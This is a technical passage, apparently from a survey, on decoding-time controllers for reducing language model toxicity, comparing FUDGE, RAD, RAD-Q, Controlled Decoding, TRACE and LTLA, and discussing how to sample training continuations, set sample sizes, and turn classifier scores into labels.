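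Mudgal and colleagues train the scorer in two ways. CD-FUDGE uses the reward of each sampled text as the target for all its prefixes. CD-Q uses the actual reward only for finished texts. For an unfinished text, the target is the average of the scorer's own predictions one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. This trains the scorer to satisfy the consistency equation from the previous section. Because the average uses the base model's probabilities, the training texts can come from any source, but training requires the base model's probability and the scorer's value for every possible next token.

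The scorer can also be used to choose between blocks of text. Software samples K blocks of, say, 32 tokens from the base model, keeps the highest-scoring one and continues from there. In a test that rewarded long responses, CD-Q with 6 blocks did about as well as generating 50 complete responses and keeping the best. For helpfulness and harmlessness, token-by-token steering hardly improved on other methods, while choosing between blocks helped substantially. Choosing the best of several complete responses worked better still. The main experiments steered PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, and none measured toxicity separately.

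The scorers' limited accuracy may partly explain the weak token-by-token result. When Mudgal and colleagues used the scorers to pick the better of two finished responses, their picks matched people's choices about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model that supplied the labels. Scoring errors can do less harm when choosing between whole blocks than between single tokens, because the blocks differ more. However, the base model has to write K blocks for each one kept, which multiplies the computation by about K. Users can still read each block as soon as it is chosen. CD-Q's scorers also worked on two other PaLM 2 models without further training, so a developer may not have to train a new controller for every update of the base model.

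*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) uses learned estimates, called twist functions, to guide a search over several texts written in parallel. A twist function assigns each unfinished text a value ideally proportional to its expected final score, so for a yes-or-no test the ideal twist function is R up to a constant factor. After each step, or every few steps, the software weights the unfinished texts by how much their values have changed, drops some with low weights and duplicates some with high ones. The twist function can also adjust the next-token probabilities directly, as the other controllers here do.

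This search can correct a bad token after the fact, which a token-by-token controller can't do. However, every parallel text needs its own pass through the base model, and as with VGB, users can't safely read any text until generation ends. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* that sampling methods of this kind need considerable computation during generation.

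### One pass per candidate or one pass for all

FUDGE and RAD feed each candidate token into the controller, while GeDi and DExperts process only the prefix and compute scores for all candidates in their output layers. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, compare the two options by building a one-pass version of RAD, which they name RAD-Q. (Mudgal and colleagues count one scorer call per token for Controlled Decoding, but Troshin and colleagues class its scorer with the models that need a pass for each candidate.)

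RAD-Q turns the prefix into a vector h of d numbers, where d is 768 for GPT-2 Small. Every token v in the vocabulary has a vector e(v) of the same length, which the language model already contains. The score is

score(v | prefix) = h · w + h · W e(v),

where training sets the vector w and the matrix W, along with most of the controller's other parameters. The term h · w is a baseline for the prefix, and the other term is the change that token v brings. The baseline is the same for every candidate, so it cancels in the softmax and only the other term steers the text. It still seems to help during training, since removing it made the steered text slightly less fluent.

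With k candidates, RAD processes k tokens at each step, while RAD-Q processes one. By Deng and Raffel's method of counting, one pass through GPT-2 Small adds about 12% to the computation of GPT-2 Large, and 20 passes add 240%. RAD-Q's computation hardly depends on k, so a developer can consider more candidates.

The one-pass design is less flexible. The correct scores form a table with a row for every prefix and a column for every token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 for GPT-2). In RAD-Q's version of this table, every row is a weighted sum of the same 768 patterns of scores, with the weights given by h, so the table's rank can't exceed 768. If the table of correct scores has a higher rank, training can't make RAD-Q reproduce it exactly. A controller that receives the candidate token as input doesn't have this limit, because all its layers can work on the prefix and token together.

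Troshin and colleagues construct a case where the limit on rank matters. For each of n first names, a rule allows one particular surname, forbids the surnames listed before it and leaves the rest unspecified. Nearly half the table's cells are therefore free, but the table has rank n however they are filled in. With more than 768 names, RAD-Q based on GPT-2 Small couldn't represent the rule exactly. Toxicity would be similarly hard to represent if the effect of most words depended on the preceding words in thousands of unrelated ways.

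RAD doesn't appear to use its extra flexibility. Troshin and colleagues computed its scores for the whole vocabulary after randomly chosen prefixes and estimated the rank of the resulting table. Even as they added prefixes, the rank stayed below the model's dimension and far below the size of the vocabulary. They also confirmed that the same kind of model can learn a higher-rank table when the data require it.

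The training data probably explain the low rank. Most longer prefixes occur only once in a collection of comments, so the data fill in only one cell in each of their rows. If every row had a single known cell, a table of rank 1 could match them all. Troshin and colleagues estimate that a rank below 256 fits the comment ratings with a mean squared error of 0.001. This shows that RAD's training data don't require a high rank, but not that the true success probabilities have low rank. A collection with many different continuations of each prompt would fill in more cells per row and could reveal more dependence on context.

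The loss of flexibility did little harm in the toxicity experiments. Troshin and colleagues trained one RAD-Q controller to imitate RAD's scores and another directly on the comment ratings. With GPT-2 Large as the base model, the first controller closely matched RAD's trade-off between toxicity and fluency, while the second produced slightly less fluent text at low toxicity. RAD-Q also performed about as well as RAD on LLaMA 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using a controller based on the much smaller TinyLlama. A developer with enough compute to run the slow design during training can therefore train the fast one to imitate it, then use only the fast one during generation.

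### How TRACE sums over the futures

TRACE, a method by Weng and colleagues, looks ahead with a hidden Markov model so that it can sum over all continuations exactly. The base model still supplies the next-token probabilities.

A hidden Markov model generates text by moving between a fixed number of hidden states. At each position it picks the next state using probabilities that depend only on the current state, then picks a token using probabilities that depend only on the new state. The states have no preset meaning, but training might produce one that tends to emit verbs and another that tends to emit insults. Weng and colleagues fitted a model with 4,096 states to ten million texts sampled from GPT-2 Large. Sampling took about 18 hours on one graphics card and fitting took another two.

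The labelling classifier, Perspective API, is too complex for an exact sum, so TRACE approximates its scores with a much simpler classifier. This gives every token in the vocabulary a weight w between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights of all the tokens in a text:

P(non-toxic | text) = w(token 1) × w(token 2) × … × w(token n).

Harmless tokens get weights near 1, and slurs get weights near 0. Weng and colleagues fitted the weights to Perspective scores for continuations generated by GPT-2 Large.

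Because the classifier is a product, the software can work backwards from the end of the text. Let B(s, t) be the expected product of all the weights after position t if the hidden Markov model is in state s at that position. At the end no tokens remain, so B is 1 for every state. One position earlier, and at every position before that,

B(s, t) = Σ P(s → s′) × m(s′) × B(s′, t + 1),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, P(s → s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′, and m(s′) is the average weight of the tokens that s′ emits.

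For example, suppose the model has two states, calm and hostile. Tokens have an average weight of 1 in the calm state and 0.5 in the hostile state. The model stays in the calm state with probability 0.9 and in the hostile state with probability 0.6.

| Tokens left | B, calm state | B, hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 1 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.89 | 0.4 × 1 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.59 |

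Each row of the table reuses the one above, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the text, even though the number of possible continuations grows exponentially. The table doesn't depend on the prompt, so TRACE computes it once for a given classifier and length and stores it for all later texts.

During generation, TRACE tracks the probability of each hidden state given the text so far. For each candidate token v, it updates these probabilities as if v had been generated, uses them to average the stored B values, and multiplies the average by w(v). Suppose that two candidates are harmless in themselves (weight 1) and two more tokens will follow. If the first candidate leads to the calm state with probability 0.8, its estimate is 0.8 × 0.89 + 0.2 × 0.59 = 0.83. If the second leads there with probability 0.3, its estimate is 0.68. TRACE multiplies the base model's probabilities by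 these estimates and rescales. The weights of earlier tokens affect all candidates equally, so they cancel.

Generating text with TRACE takes about 1.1 times as long as with GPT-2 Large alone when texts are generated one at a time. Adapting TRACE to a new attribute is also fast, because only the weights change and the hidden Markov model stays the same. Weng and colleagues needed about ten seconds to fit weights to tens of thousands of texts, and about three seconds to adapt it to imitate each of 76 fictional and historical characters. To combine attributes, they multiply the weights token by token. One combination made GPT-2 Large's texts more political while keeping the reduction in toxicity.

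Computing the sum exactly requires a crude classifier that multiplies together one weight per token. Weng and colleagues measured how closely this classifier and a neural one matched the toxicity scores they were meant to reproduce. The cross-entropy, for which lower is better, was 0.386 for the product of weights and 0.007 for the neural classifier. With a single weight per token, a classifier can't distinguish "kill the process" from a threat to kill someone, or detect the cruelty in "people like you should never have been born", where each word is harmless.

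TRACE nevertheless reached lower toxicity scores on GPT-2 Large than the figures Weng and colleagues list for GeDi and FUDGE, which use more complex classifiers. Weng and colleagues conclude that an exact calculation with a simple classifier can beat an approximate calculation with a better one. That is plausible, but the hidden Markov model is also an approximation, and the comparison changes several things at once. In texts of only 20 tokens, Perspective's high scores may also depend heavily on individual offensive words, which would suit a classifier that works word by word, so longer and subtler texts would be a harder test.

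### What LTLA adds

Yidou-Weng and colleagues, some of whom also developed TRACE, found that the prefix has little effect on the predictions of TRACE's hidden Markov model. In the phrase "they fired the coach after just one", replacing "coach" with "employee" barely changed the probabilities for the next word, although "season" and "game" should be much more likely after "coach". With 4,096 (2¹²) states, the model can carry at most 12 bits of information from the prefix to the continuation, and it predicts badly if those bits leave out useful information.

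Learning to Look Ahead (LTLA) uses the base model's representation of the prefix to determine what information is passed on. GPT-2 Large already computes this representation, a vector of 1,280 numbers. LTLA adds one trained linear layer that turns the vector into a probability for each of the 4,096 hidden states. The hidden Markov model then looks ahead as in TRACE. The 12-bit limit remains, but LTLA uses those bits better, improving the perplexity of predicted continuations by roughly 10 to 15%, and by 60% for the next token alone.

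LTLA runs GPT-2 Large once on the prefix, then uses a single step of the hidden Markov model to work out how each candidate token would change the state probabilities. Running GPT-2 Large again for every candidate would take about 50,000 passes per step. LTLA also uses the same hidden Markov model for all prefixes, so it can keep using the stored backward table. If a network produced a new hidden Markov model for each prefix, LTLA would have to recompute the table at every token. Generation with LTLA takes 1.14 times as long as with GPT-2 Large alone.

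LTLA reduced toxicity only slightly more than TRACE did. On GPT-2 Large, expected maximum toxicity was 0.163 with TRACE and 0.152 with LTLA. LTLA still uses the classifier with one weight per token, so a better forecast of the text doesn't help with meanings that this classifier can't represent. The stronger reason to use LTLA may be that it can account for context outside the text. Yidou-Weng and colleagues applied it to Qwen2-VL, a two-billion-parameter model that describes images. There, the base model's vector also contains information about the picture.

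LTLA is also less general than TRACE. Weng and colleagues fitted TRACE's hidden Markov model to texts that GPT-2 Large wrote without prompts, and reused it for every attribute. For detoxification with LTLA, Yidou-Weng and colleagues fitted a separate model to continuations of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. A developer who expects very different prompts may have to sample new continuations and fit the model again.

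### Matching the design to the job

With a small base model, RAD-Q, TRACE and LTLA are better choices because they take less compute to run. With a large one, any small controller adds almost no compute relative to the model's own, so other differences matter more. A developer who already has many human-rated texts can train RAD-Q without sampling from the base model. A developer who expects the labelling classifier to change, as users of Perspective API now must, can refit TRACE's weights in seconds, although a new base model requires about a day of sampling and fitting on one graphics card. Where toxicity depends on context more than on single words, a neural controller such as FUDGE, RAD or Controlled Decoding is the better starting point, preferably trained on the base model's own continuations. These designs can be trained on different data from what their inventors used. For example,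 RAD would work the same way with classifier scores for sampled continuations instead of human ratings for comments.

The table lists the data and labels from the published versions of the papers. It also gives each method's computation or running time relative to generation without steering, with GPT-2 Large as the base model unless another is listed. The figures for GeDi, DExperts and RAD are estimates of computation, and the RAD-Q figure follows from the same method, while those for TRACE and LTLA are running times. Small differences between the figures therefore mean little.

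| Design | Training texts | Labels | Extra work during generation | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Labelled texts | Class of each text | Gradient step and second pass through the base model per token | 4 (estimated), 40 or more (timed) |
| GeDi | Comments | Human ratings, hard | Two passes through GPT-2 Medium per token | 1.9 |
| DExperts | Comments | Human ratings, hard | Two passes through GPT-2 Large per token | 3.0; 1.02 on LLaMA 65B |
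| FUDGE | Base model's samples, or outside texts | Rule-based check or human labels, hard | Small classifier on 200 candidates per token | No ratio reported; far faster than PPLM |
| RAD | Comments | Human ratings, soft | GPT-2 Small on each of 20 candidates per token | 3.4; 1.03 on LLaMA 65B |
| RAD-Q | Comments | Human ratings or RAD's scores, soft | One pass through GPT-2 Small per token | About 1.1 |
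| Controlled Decoding, single tokens | Base model's samples; any texts for CD-Q | Reward scores, soft | Scorer's values for all candidates per token | No ratio reported |
| Controlled Decoding, blocks | Same as for single tokens | Reward scores, soft | K sampled blocks for each one kept | About K |
| Twist functions | Base model's samples | Scores of finished texts | Several texts in parallel | Grows with the number of texts |
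| TRACE | Base model's samples | Perspective scores, soft | One step of a hidden Markov model per token | 1.1 |
| LTLA | Base model's samples | Perspective scores, soft | One linear layer and one step of a hidden Markov model per token | 1.14 |

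## Collecting continuations: from which model, on which prompts, and how many

Most controllers need sample texts before they can estimate anything. The developer chooses which model writes them, which prompts it continues and how many texts to collect. Toxic continuations are usually rare, so the number of texts needed depends mainly on how many of them are toxic.

### Why the base model should write the texts

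R describes the base model's own continuations, so training the controller on other writers' texts can make its estimates of R wrong. Suppose token A has probability 0.6, token B has probability 0.4, and the base model's continuations are nontoxic 95% of the time after either. The ideal rule then leaves both probabilities unchanged. But if online comments are nontoxic only 50% of the time after A and 90% after B, a controller trained on them would lower A's probability to 0.45 without making the base model's output any less toxic.

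Meng and colleagues raise the same objection to FUDGE when its classifier is trained on outside texts. Tian and colleagues require the training text to be sampled from the base model. They took their prompts from a dataset that also contains human-written sentences, but trained the controller only on sentences the base model generated.

R can depend on the sampling settings as well as the base model. Nucleus sampling, for example, never picks the least likely words, so R can differ from its value under plain sampling. It is safest to collect continuations with the settings that the finished system will use. Changing the controller's strength doesn't require new samples, because R describes the unsteered model.

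Text written by a language model tends to be more repetitive than human text, but this matters less for training a controller than for fine-tuning, because a controller learns only to predict how the samples end, not to imitate them. When Yang and Klein fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on its own samples to write about given topics, the distinct score for single words fell from 0.35 to 0.29. FUDGE's controller learned from the same samples, and its steered texts scored 0.34.

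### NADO's translation experiment

The best-known evidence for using the base model's own texts comes from translation. Meng and colleagues compared NADO with FUDGE on translating transcripts of informal Spanish conversations into formal English, with the pretrained translation model MarianMT as the base model.

FUDGE's controller was trained on about 105,000 English sentences labelled as formal or informal, none of them generated by the base model. For NADO, Meng and colleagues picked 10,000 Spanish texts and sampled eight translations of each from MarianMT, 80,000 in all. They labelled the finished translations with the same formality classifier that FUDGE used. BLEU measured how closely the results matched fluent human translations, and a separate classifier rated their formality.

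| Method | Training texts | BLEU | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MarianMT without steering | None | 16.98 | 0.45 |
| FUDGE | About 105,000 external sentences | 17.96 | 0.51 |
| NADO, plain sampling | 80,000 translations by MarianMT | 20.84 | 0.54 |
| NADO, temperature 1.25 | 80,000 translations by MarianMT | 21.04 | 0.53 |
| NADO, temperature 1.67 | 80,000 translations by MarianMT | 20.77 | 0.52 |

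NADO's lead of almost three BLEU points is large, and Meng and colleagues attribute it to the match between the training texts and the base model. But the two methods also differed in other ways:

- NADO's controller shared MarianMT's encoder, so it could read the Spanish sentence. FUDGE's controller saw only the English words written so far.
- NADO used a three-layer transformer decoder, while FUDGE used a small recurrent network.
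- NADO's training included the penalty for inconsistent estimates.
- NADO's samples were translations of the kind of conversation used in the test. FUDGE's sentences were about entertainment and music.
- FUDGE rescored only the 200 most probable tokens. This probably mattered little, because both methods always took the top-scoring token.

Access to the Spanish sentence could explain much of the gain in BLEU, since a controller with information about what remains to be translated is less likely to damage the meaning. Separating these effects would require training the same network on both sets of texts, which Meng and colleagues didn't do. They also reported no error bars.

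External texts can work well for reducing toxicity. DExperts learned entirely from human-rated comments, and Liu and colleagues found that it cut GPT-2 Large's probability of toxicity from 0.52 to 0.13. The theoretical case for using the base model's own texts is strong, but it is still unclear how much they help in practice.

### How rarity drives the sample size

If 4% of continuations are toxic, a collection of 10,000 contains about 400 toxic ones. Most of the other 9,600 add little to the controller's training because they are redundant examples of ordinary, harmless text.

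Suppose the true toxic rate is q and the developer estimates it from n independent continuations. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is

√(q(1 − q) / n).

For this to equal a fraction r of the rate itself, the developer needs

n = (1 − q) / (q × r²).

With a rate of 1% and a tolerated error of a tenth of that rate, n is 0.99 / (0.01 × 0.01), or 9,900.

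| Toxic rate | Continuations needed for a 10% relative error | Toxic ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 90 |
| 4% | 2,400 | 96 |
| 1% | 9,900 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 99,900 | 100 |

The last column hardly changes because a relative error of 10% requires roughly 100 toxic examples, however rare they are. Halving the error to 5% requires about 400.

These figures are for a single rate, but a controller has to estimate R after a huge number of prefixes. Suppose a risky opening appears in one of every 1,000 continuations, and only 20% of those end well, so R is 0.2. A collection of 10,000 continuations contains about ten with this opening, which gives the estimate of R a standard error of about 0.13. An estimate of 0.1 would be unsurprising, and it would halve the weight of the token that leads to this opening. The same kind of error is harmless after a safe prefix. If the true toxic rate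 there is 1% and the estimate is 1.1%, the estimate of R is 0.989 instead of 0.99.

A neural controller can do better than this calculation suggests because it pools similar prefixes, so it doesn't need ten copies of each exact opening. But it has little chance of learning a form of abuse that never occurs in the samples. Collecting more continuations reduces only the sampling error, because the labelling classifier makes the same mistakes in a larger collection.

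Splitting the goal into parts can help when few sampled texts meet all of it. For their poetry experiment, Yang and Klein sampled 10 million texts from GPT-2 Medium that contained essentially no correct couplets. Their method, FUDGE, still learned the task because they trained separate predictors for metre, rhyme and the end of a sentence, and many ordinary texts meet one of these conditions by chance.

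This trick doesn't carry over to toxicity, where failure is the rare outcome. A developer could train separate controllers to avoid insults, threats and attacks on identity, but each of these is rarer than toxicity as a whole, so each controller would have fewer examples to learn from.

### Choosing the prompts

The simplest way to collect more toxic continuations is to use prompts that are more likely to produce them. If 2% of continuations are toxic, 10,000 of them contain about 200 toxic ones. Replacing half the prompts with ones whose continuations are toxic 30% of the time raises this to about 1,600.

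Choosing some prompts more often than others doesn't bias the estimates of R, the probability of a good ending given a prefix, because R doesn't depend on how often the developer chooses that prefix. The base model still writes every continuation, so the samples need no correction. The mix of prompts only affects where the controller is most accurate. The collection should still include ordinary prompts, because the controller also has to learn when not to steer the base model.

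The mix of texts matters more when the controller is too simple to fit the labels. For example, TRACE gives "kill" a single weight, which is a compromise between the word's uses in the training texts. A collection full of threats would produce a harsher weight than one full of software manuals.

For toxicity, Weng et al. and Yidou-Weng et al. took both their training and test prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Their good results may not extend to conversations or long stories, which look quite different from half a sentence from a web page.

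### Several continuations of one prompt

Continuations of the same prompt tend to have similar labels, so they carry less information about the overall toxic rate than the same number of independent texts. If there are n continuations in total, m for each prompt, and ρ is the correlation between the labels of two continuations of the same prompt, the collection is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

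independent ones. With 400 prompts, 25 continuations of each and a correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 texts are worth about 2,900. NADO's translation experiment was close to the extreme case. Meng and colleagues note that the eight translations of a sentence were usually identical, so the 80,000 samples probably held not much more information than 10,000.

For steering, however, it helps to have several continuations of each prompt, because a controller has to compare the possible next tokens after a given prefix. With only one continuation per prompt, the controller may mostly learn which prompts tend to lead to toxic text, and that doesn't help it choose between tokens. Two continuations of the same prompt, one toxic and one not, show which wording made the difference.

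Such pairs occur more often when each prompt is sampled more times. For a prompt with a toxic rate of 4%, the chance of at least one toxic continuation is 28% with eight samples and 86% with 48. Tian and colleagues drew 48 samples per prompt from GPT-2, about 1.5 million in all, but only ten from the larger Alpaca model, about 300,000 in all. They chose these numbers to fit their computing budget, and list the large number of samples as a limitation of the method.

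When the same short prefix appears with several different labels, the controller has to learn their average. RAD-Q can avoid this by being trained to imitate RAD, which has already learned the average and provides one fixed target for each prefix and token. Troshin and colleagues suggest that this is why the imitating version did slightly better.

Most longer prefixes occur only once in the data, with only one of their possible next tokens. To cover the others, Troshin and colleagues picked a random token from the vocabulary at each position and penalised RAD-Q for giving it a score far from the prefix's baseline. The controller then tends to leave a token's probability unchanged when it has no evidence about that token. Dropping this penalty made the steered text somewhat less fluent.

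### How long the continuations should be

R also depends on how much text is still to come. Suppose the base model has a constant 0.2% chance of turning toxic at each token. About 4% of 20-token continuations would be toxic, compared with 33% of 200-token continuations. A controller trained on the short texts would underestimate the chance of toxicity in the long ones, so the training texts should be about as long as those the system will write.

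Long texts give a noisier training signal, though. If an insult appears at token 180, every earlier prefix gets the label "toxic", including many that had nothing to do with the insult. The early prefixes therefore need many samples. Longer continuations also add prefixes without adding classifier labels. A collection of 10,000 continuations of 20 tokens has 200,000 prefixes but only 10,000 classifier labels.

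RAD reduces the noise by giving later prefixes more weight in training. According to the formula in Troshin and colleagues, a prefix's weight is its length divided by the sum of the lengths of all prefixes of that text. In a 20-token text, the last prefix counts 20 times as much as the first. The sum is 210 for a 20-token text and 820 for a 40-token one, so an opening shared by both counts about four times as much in the shorter text. This biases the estimate for that opening towards short texts, which a developer can avoid by sampling continuations of equal length.

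Some controllers can predict further ahead than the length of their training texts. Yidou-Weng and colleagues trained LTLA on continuations of up to 32 tokens, cutting each at a random point so that the model learned to predict the second part from the first. They then used it to steer continuations of 1,000 tokens, with a lookahead of 128 tokens. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.369 to 0.156.

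This result is encouraging, but it may not show that LTLA prevents isolated insults, because a single insult probably has less effect on the score of a long text. GPT-2 Large without steering scored slightly lower on these long texts than on short ones (0.385), even though a long text offers more chances for abuse.

### Sampling at a higher temperature

A developer can also sample from the base model at a temperature T above 1. This raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, which makes unlikely tokens more common. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.96 and 0.04, a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.83 and 0.17.

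Meng and colleagues suggest this for tasks where the base model keeps writing nearly the same text. But the samples then come from a different distribution, and a controller trained on them directly would learn the wrong R. To correct for this, training multiplies each text's loss by the weight

w(text) = p(text) / s(text),

where p is the base model's probability and s is the probability under the altered sampling. A text that the altered sampling produces four times too often gets a weight of 1/4. On average the weighted loss equals the loss on ordinary samples, because

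Σ s(text) × w(text) × loss(text) = Σ p(text) × loss(text).

Meng and colleagues give the weight as p(text) to the power 1 − 1/T. This is correct up to a constant if the temperature applies to the distribution over whole texts. But software normally applies it one token at a time and rescales after each token, by factors that differ from text to text. It is safer to record each text's probability at temperature 1 and at temperature T during sampling, and divide the first by the second.

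The correction removes the bias but can add a lot of variance, because a few texts with large weights may dominate. A common measure of this effect is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where the sums run over the collected texts. It equals the number of texts when all weights are equal. The table shows its approximate value for 10,000 texts of 20 tokens, assuming each token is a choice between a word with probability 0.96 and one with probability 0.04.

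| Temperature | How often the rarer word appears | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 10,000 |
| 1.25 | 7% | 7,300 |
| 2 | 17% | 1,050 |

The loss grows quickly with length because the weights of the individual tokens multiply. In the translation experiment, a temperature of 1.25 gave the best BLEU score, while 1.67 did slightly worse than plain sampling on both measures. These differences are small and could be due to chance.

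Raising the temperature is also an imprecise way to find toxic text, because it makes every unlikely word more common, including misplaced prepositions as well as slurs. Open-ended continuations are already varied, so the extra variety helps less than it does in translation.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling uses the same weights but draws more of the texts that matter for training. Meng and colleagues use a partly trained controller to steer the base model while it writes new training samples. Success was rare in their keyword tasks. In one test on news sentences, where only the controller received the keywords, the unsteered base model covered 0.9% of them. A preliminary version of the controller, trained on successful examples, raised this to 66.7%, and further training with importance sampling raised it to 92.3%.

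For toxicity, the developer would reverse the steering so that the base model writes more toxic text. Suppose this raises the toxic share from 4% to 40% without changing the relative odds among toxic texts or among non-toxic ones. Each toxic text then gets a weight of 0.1 and each non-toxic text a weight of 1.6. A collection of 10,000 contains 4,000 toxic texts, which together count as 400, the number expected in 10,000 ordinary samples. But the standard error of the estimated toxic rate falls from 0.20 percentage points to 0.05.

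A real controller also changes the relative odds among toxic texts, which can make some of them too rare to sample reliably. Suppose a toxic text has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the base model, but the partly trained controller fails to detect that it is toxic and makes it 100 times rarer. Its weight is then 100. Ordinary sampling would produce it about ten times in 10,000 texts. The altered sampling will probably miss it, and if it does turn up, it counts as 100 texts. Capping the weights limits how much a single text can count, but introduces some bias.

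If the altered sampling can never produce a text that the base model could, no weight can correct for its absence. Mixing in some ordinary samples prevents this. It makes sense to try riskier prompts first, because they need no weights, and to keep importance sampling for base models that are rarely toxic on any realistic prompt.

### The two sample sizes in TRACE

TRACE's hidden Markov model learned from 10 million unlabelled texts, but its toxicity classifier learned from a much smaller labelled set. Weng and colleagues don't give the set's exact size, but they say the larger labelled sets in their experiments contain tens of thousands of texts.

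The number of parameters explains the difference. With 4,096 hidden states and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the hidden Markov model has more than 220 million parameters. The classifier has one weight per token, or about 50,000. The split is convenient because unlabelled texts take only computing time to produce, whereas each label requires a call to Perspective API.

Even tens of thousands of labelled texts are a small training set for this classifier. For example, 30,000 continuations of 20 tokens contain 600,000 tokens, an average of 12 for each entry in the vocabulary. Most of those tokens are common words, so many rare slurs would appear only once or never.

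Weng and colleagues tested the effect of the unlabelled collection by fitting two hidden Markov models for Gemma-2B, a small Google model, with the same settings but different numbers of texts. They evaluated both on 1,000 prompts.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity | Probability of toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B without steering | 0.359 | 0.23 | 15.75 |
| TRACE, 1 million texts | 0.195 | 0.03 | 16.78 |
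| TRACE, 10 million texts | 0.189 | 0.02 | 17.68 |

The table only weakly supports Weng and colleagues' conclusion that more data for the hidden Markov model directly improves control. With the first million texts, the model already achieved more than 95% of the reduction in expected maximum toxicity seen with the larger collection. The difference in the probability of toxicity amounts to about 30 prompts against 20, which could be chance. Perplexity also rose with the larger collection, so that version may have steered more strongly. Raising the steering strength of the 1-million-text version might have given the same result, so a fair comparison would adjust both to the same perplexity. For a developer with limited computing time, 1 million texts looks like a reasonable start.

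### How many labelled examples are enough

Liu and colleagues trained DExperts on five amounts of human-rated comments, from 40,960 to 10.24 million tokens, and measured toxicity on 1,000 prompts. Training on the smallest set, about 650 comments, took about three minutes on one graphics card and reduced expected maximum toxicity from 0.527 to about the level of GeDi, which scored 0.363. Larger sets reduced it further, and the full version of DExperts reached 0.314.

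Each model was trained for one pass over its data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more data from that of longer training. DExperts also starts from language models pretrained on web text that contains plenty of abuse, so it may need only a few examples to get them to generate it. A controller that has to learn the success probability of every prefix could need many more.

The comments were also preselected. Liu and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if at least half the annotators had marked it so, and as non-toxic if none had. A developer who samples from a base model can't select from already labelled examples. If 4% of continuations are toxic, the developer would have to sample and label about 16,000 to find 650 toxic ones.

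Weng and colleagues' role-playing experiment also used little labelled data, with about 300 question-and-answer pairs per character. TRACE imitated most of the characters better than a written instruction did, but the same classifier steered the text and scored the results, which favours TRACE. Weng and colleagues didn't vary the number of pairs.

No one seems to have directly tested how the number of labels affects controllers trained on a classifier's labels for the base model's own continuations. Meng and colleagues and Tian and colleagues each used one fixed number. Weng and colleagues varied only the unlabelled texts, and Yidou-Weng and colleagues used 10 million sequences for each of their GPT-2 models without testing fewer.

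A developer can fill this gap for a particular base model with modest effort. They can train the controller on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the labelled continuations, adjust the steering strength so that the steered texts have similar perplexity, and compare toxicity on new prompts. If toxicity is still clearly lower with all of the data than with half, more labels are likely to help.

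## Turning classifier scores into training labels

A developer can train the controller on the labelling classifier's raw scores, or first apply a threshold to them or reshape them. The developer also has to choose a loss, the measure of error that training reduces. These choices affect which tokens the controller learns to avoid.

### What a score of 0.7 means

Perspective's scores measure the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. A score of 0.7 corresponds to a 70% probability of toxicity only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that people would call about 70% of the texts with this score toxic.

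Welbl and colleagues describe Perspective's scores as calibrated. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection that was half toxic and half non-toxic. Both could be partly right, since a score can be accurate for an even mix but far too high where toxic text is rare.

Bayes' theorem gives the size of the error. When half the texts are toxic, a score of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3 that a text is toxic. If only 4% are toxic, and toxic and non-toxic texts each look the same as before, those odds are multiplied by 4/96, which gives a probability of about 9%. If 10% are toxic, the probability is about 21%.

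In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) had five trained annotators judge 1,000 tweets sent to candidates in the 2017 UK election, spread evenly over the range of Perspective toxicity scores. At a score of about 0.7, the probability that most annotators called a tweet toxic was only about 0.2. This result depends partly on the choice of annotators, since one called 12 of the tweets toxic and another called 103 toxic. It also comes from tweets and an older version of Perspective, so a developer can't assume that the same scores correspond to the same probabilities for a language model's output.

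Vidgen and colleagues corrected the scores by fitting a rising curve that converts each score into the estimated probability that people would call the text toxic. On held-out tweets, this reduced the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), from 0.25 to 0.06. The starting value was poor, since always guessing 0.5 also gives 0.25, but the test set contained many more high-scoring tweets than an ordinary sample would. Additional annotations were bringing smaller gains by the time there were 1,000, so a developer could do the same for a base model with a modest amount of human labelling. The correction makes the scores easier to interpret, but it doesn't make the classifier better at telling toxic text from non-toxic text.

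### Keeping the score or applying a threshold

Unlike a soft label, a hard label discards how far a score is from the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, texts scoring 0.51 and 0.99 get the same label, and texts scoring 0.49 and 0.51 get opposite ones. Small samples are especially sensitive to the threshold. For one candidate in Vidgen and colleagues' data, lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 raised the number of tweets labelled toxic from two to ten.

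The threshold also determines how much of the training set counts as toxic. Welbl and colleagues' figures for C4, the collection of web pages they filtered, show how wide the range can be:

| Toxicity threshold | Share of C4 documents above it |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 43% |
| 0.05 | 78% |

A low threshold labels a larger share of texts as toxic. By the formula in the previous section, estimating a rate of 0.6% to within a tenth of its value takes about 16,600 texts, while a rate of 15% takes fewer than 600. But most of the added toxic labels go to texts that the classifier scores as probably harmless, so the controller learns to avoid much more than abuse.

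The choice of label can reverse which token the controller favors. Suppose every continuation of token A scores 0.4 for toxicity, while 60% of token B's continuations score 0.1 and the other 40% score 0.9.

| Label | R after A | R after B |
|---|---|---|
| Soft (1 minus the toxicity score) | 0.60 | 0.58 |
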